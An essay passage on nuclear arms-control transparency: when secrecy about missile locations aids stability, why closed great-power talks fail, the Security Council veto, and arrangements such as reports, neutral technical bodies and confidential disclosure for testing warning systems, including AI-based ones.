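Some secrecy makes nuclear war less likely. Suppose a country hides ten missiles among 100 shelters, and its enemy has 40 warheads that each destroy one shelter. If the enemy picks shelters at random, it will destroy four missiles on average. If it knows where the missiles are, it needs only ten warheads to destroy them all. A leader who is sure that about six missiles will survive can wait when an alarm sounds, but one who might lose all ten has a reason to launch immediately. People in countries without nuclear weapons, such as Mexico and Kenya, are therefore safer if the locations stay secret. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that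 if China were more confident that its weapons would survive an attack, it would have one less reason to avoid talks on risk.

Hartwell and Spilman describe further dangers. A rival might use information collected for verification to plan an attack. A weaker state can benefit from leaving stronger ones unsure how advanced its weapons are. Engineering details of a warhead could save another country years of work and make its programme harder to detect.

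These are good reasons to keep particular facts secret. In the shelter example, the enemy gains nothing from learning that there are ten missiles, because it still does not know where they are. A description of how officers check an alarm, unlike a warhead design, would not help anyone build a bomb. ORF suggests that governments also conceal their military AI to keep a competitive advantage over rivals. That may be sensible for each government, but it does not protect other states. Part of the secrecy may be habit, since many nuclear programmes began in extreme secrecy and, as Hartwell and Spilman note, such habits tend to last unless leaders push for change.

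### The case for letting other states in

Closed talks depend on good relations, so they tend to stop when the danger is greatest. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. The two had met only three times under President Joe Biden. China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

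The same quarrels have hindered open meetings. Disputes over Ukraine and Iran prevented agreement at the last two NPT review conferences. But the parties still met, recorded their disagreements and set dates for the next meetings. In a crisis, an open forum is more likely to keep meeting than to produce detailed commitments.

Non-nuclear states also suspect that the nuclear powers share an interest in promising little. The five powers' joint effort to weaken the 2026 draft supports this suspicion, as does the P5 process, which the Arms Control Association says has produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament. But the United States and the Soviet Union did accept painful limits when each got the same from the other. They have been much less willing to accept limits when all they would gain is other states' approval.

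Two rivals can also agree on a level of risk that outsiders would reject. The United States and Russia both keep missiles ready to launch at short notice, and each may find this tolerable as long as the other has no advantage. Neither has to consider the danger to Mexico or Kenya, so closed talks could produce an agreement that satisfies both and still leaves most of the world exposed.

In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) argues that nearly every commitment made in Shenzhen either shields the three leaders from accountability or repeats an old promise. The clearest evidence is a passage in which the leaders stress state consent and warn international courts not to exceed their powers.

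The two kinds of forum have sometimes helped each other. Chatham House notes that the United States and the Soviet Union put aside their differences at the 1985 NPT review conference, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and helped the conference reach consensus. It argues that a persistent group of non-nuclear states could now make obstruction politically more damaging, but that this pressure alone will not change the five nuclear powers' behaviour.

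### Why the Security Council cannot enforce a rule on the five

The UN Security Council is the only UN body that can order sanctions or authorise force. Except on procedural matters, its decisions need votes from nine of its 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. The United States could therefore defeat a resolution ordering it to let its officers see separate sensor readings again, even if the other 14 members voted for it. The UN Charter requires a member to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement to a dispute that member is involved in, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

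The United States used its veto this way in 1986 to block a resolution calling on it to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua. Eleven members of the Council voted for the resolution.

The veto can also protect nuclear powers that are not permanent members. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, ending its work, although 13 members voted in favour and China abstained. The Council can act when all five permanent members agree. It condemned India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests in 1998 and imposed sanctions on North Korea from 2006, but none of the three gave up its weapons.

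Governments still have some options when a veto blocks a resolution they support. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of any veto to debate it. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, and twelve days later other states could question its reasons in the Assembly. After the veto on North Korea, 11 governments, including Japan and South Korea, set up their own team to monitor the sanctions. These responses can embarrass a permanent member, but they cannot compel it to do anything.

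Removing the veto would require amending the UN Charter, and an amendment takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it. China, Russia and the United States promised at Shenzhen to reform the UN, but gave no sign that they would limit their own vetoes.

### Arrangements between the two

Non-nuclear states could get more from closed talks without joining them. The easiest change would be for the five nuclear-weapon states to report on the P5 process to all NPT parties after each round, giving the dates, subjects, agreed steps and points still in dispute. If they had discussed AI in warning systems, other states would know to ask about it. Officials might speak less freely if they expected a public summary, but the report need not attribute views to anyone. The five would also have to agree on the text, and could reduce it to a few empty sentences.

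Non-nuclear states can host talks or try to broker them. Switzerland hosted the New START commission, but hosting gave it no right to listen. A broker can do more by offering a practical service. In 1986 Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The United States was not interested in a halt, but that summer the Soviet Union allowed private American scientists to install seismic instruments near its main test site, which suggested that close monitoring was more achievable than governments had claimed.

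A neutral technical body could do the groundwork for a treaty before governments are ready to negotiate one. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could detect nuclear tests by sharing seismic data. The group ran large trials over the following years, and negotiators of the 1996 test-ban treaty based its monitoring network on this work. A similar group could design tests for warning software, including simulated false alarms and contradictory sensor readings. Each nuclear power could then run the tests itself and publish the results.

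Two later cases show how such a body can fail. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that would check plutonium from dismantled weapons and show inspectors only whether a sample passed or failed. They solved much of the technical problem, but the two governments never put the system into use. States that host monitoring instruments can also switch them off. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion during a Russian weapons test, several Russian stations in the test-ban network stopped sending data.

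Nuclear powers could also disclose secrets to a few states they trust. The United States and Britain already discuss nuclear policy confidentially with non-nuclear allies in a NATO committee. Those allies rely on the weapons for protection, so they have little reason to tell the rest of the world about a problem. A more independent group might have some members chosen by the nuclear power and some by the other NPT parties. Its members could hear in private how officers check an alarm, and could question the people responsible. They could then state publicly whether they were satisfied.

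Britain and Norway have shown that a non-nuclear state can take part in sensitive work without learning how to build a bomb. From 2007 their experts practised inspecting the dismantling of a mock warhead, using a detector that hid the measurements and showed only a yes or no. But judging a procedure is harder than measuring plutonium, and states outside the group would have to trust its members' judgement.

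Each arrangement asks something of both sides.

| Arrangement | What nuclear powers give up | What other states give up |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on closed talks | Control over whether anyone learns what they discussed | A seat at the talks and the chance to ask questions there |
| A non-nuclear host or broker | Some control over the agenda | Public criticism from the broker, which has to stay acceptable to both sides |
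| A neutral technical body | The freedom to choose their own tests | Access to the software itself |
| Confidential disclosure to a few states | Some secrecy, with a risk of leaks | Their own view of the evidence |

Non-nuclear states should be wary of an agreement that lets them take part but gives them no information. They would learn more from a technical report than from hosting or attending a summit. The nuclear powers would have to accept that outsiders may publicly call their procedures inadequate. If those powers insist on approving every conclusion, the findings would differ little from a government press release.

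Some nuclear powers could start without waiting for all nine. The United States and Russia could tell other states, after a delay, about any warning they had exchanged under the 1971 agreement. They could say only that a false alarm or an intrusion had occurred, how far up the chain of command it had gone, and whether they had fixed the cause. Sensor data and alarm thresholds could stay secret. Rivals already entitled to the warning would learn little new from the public version.
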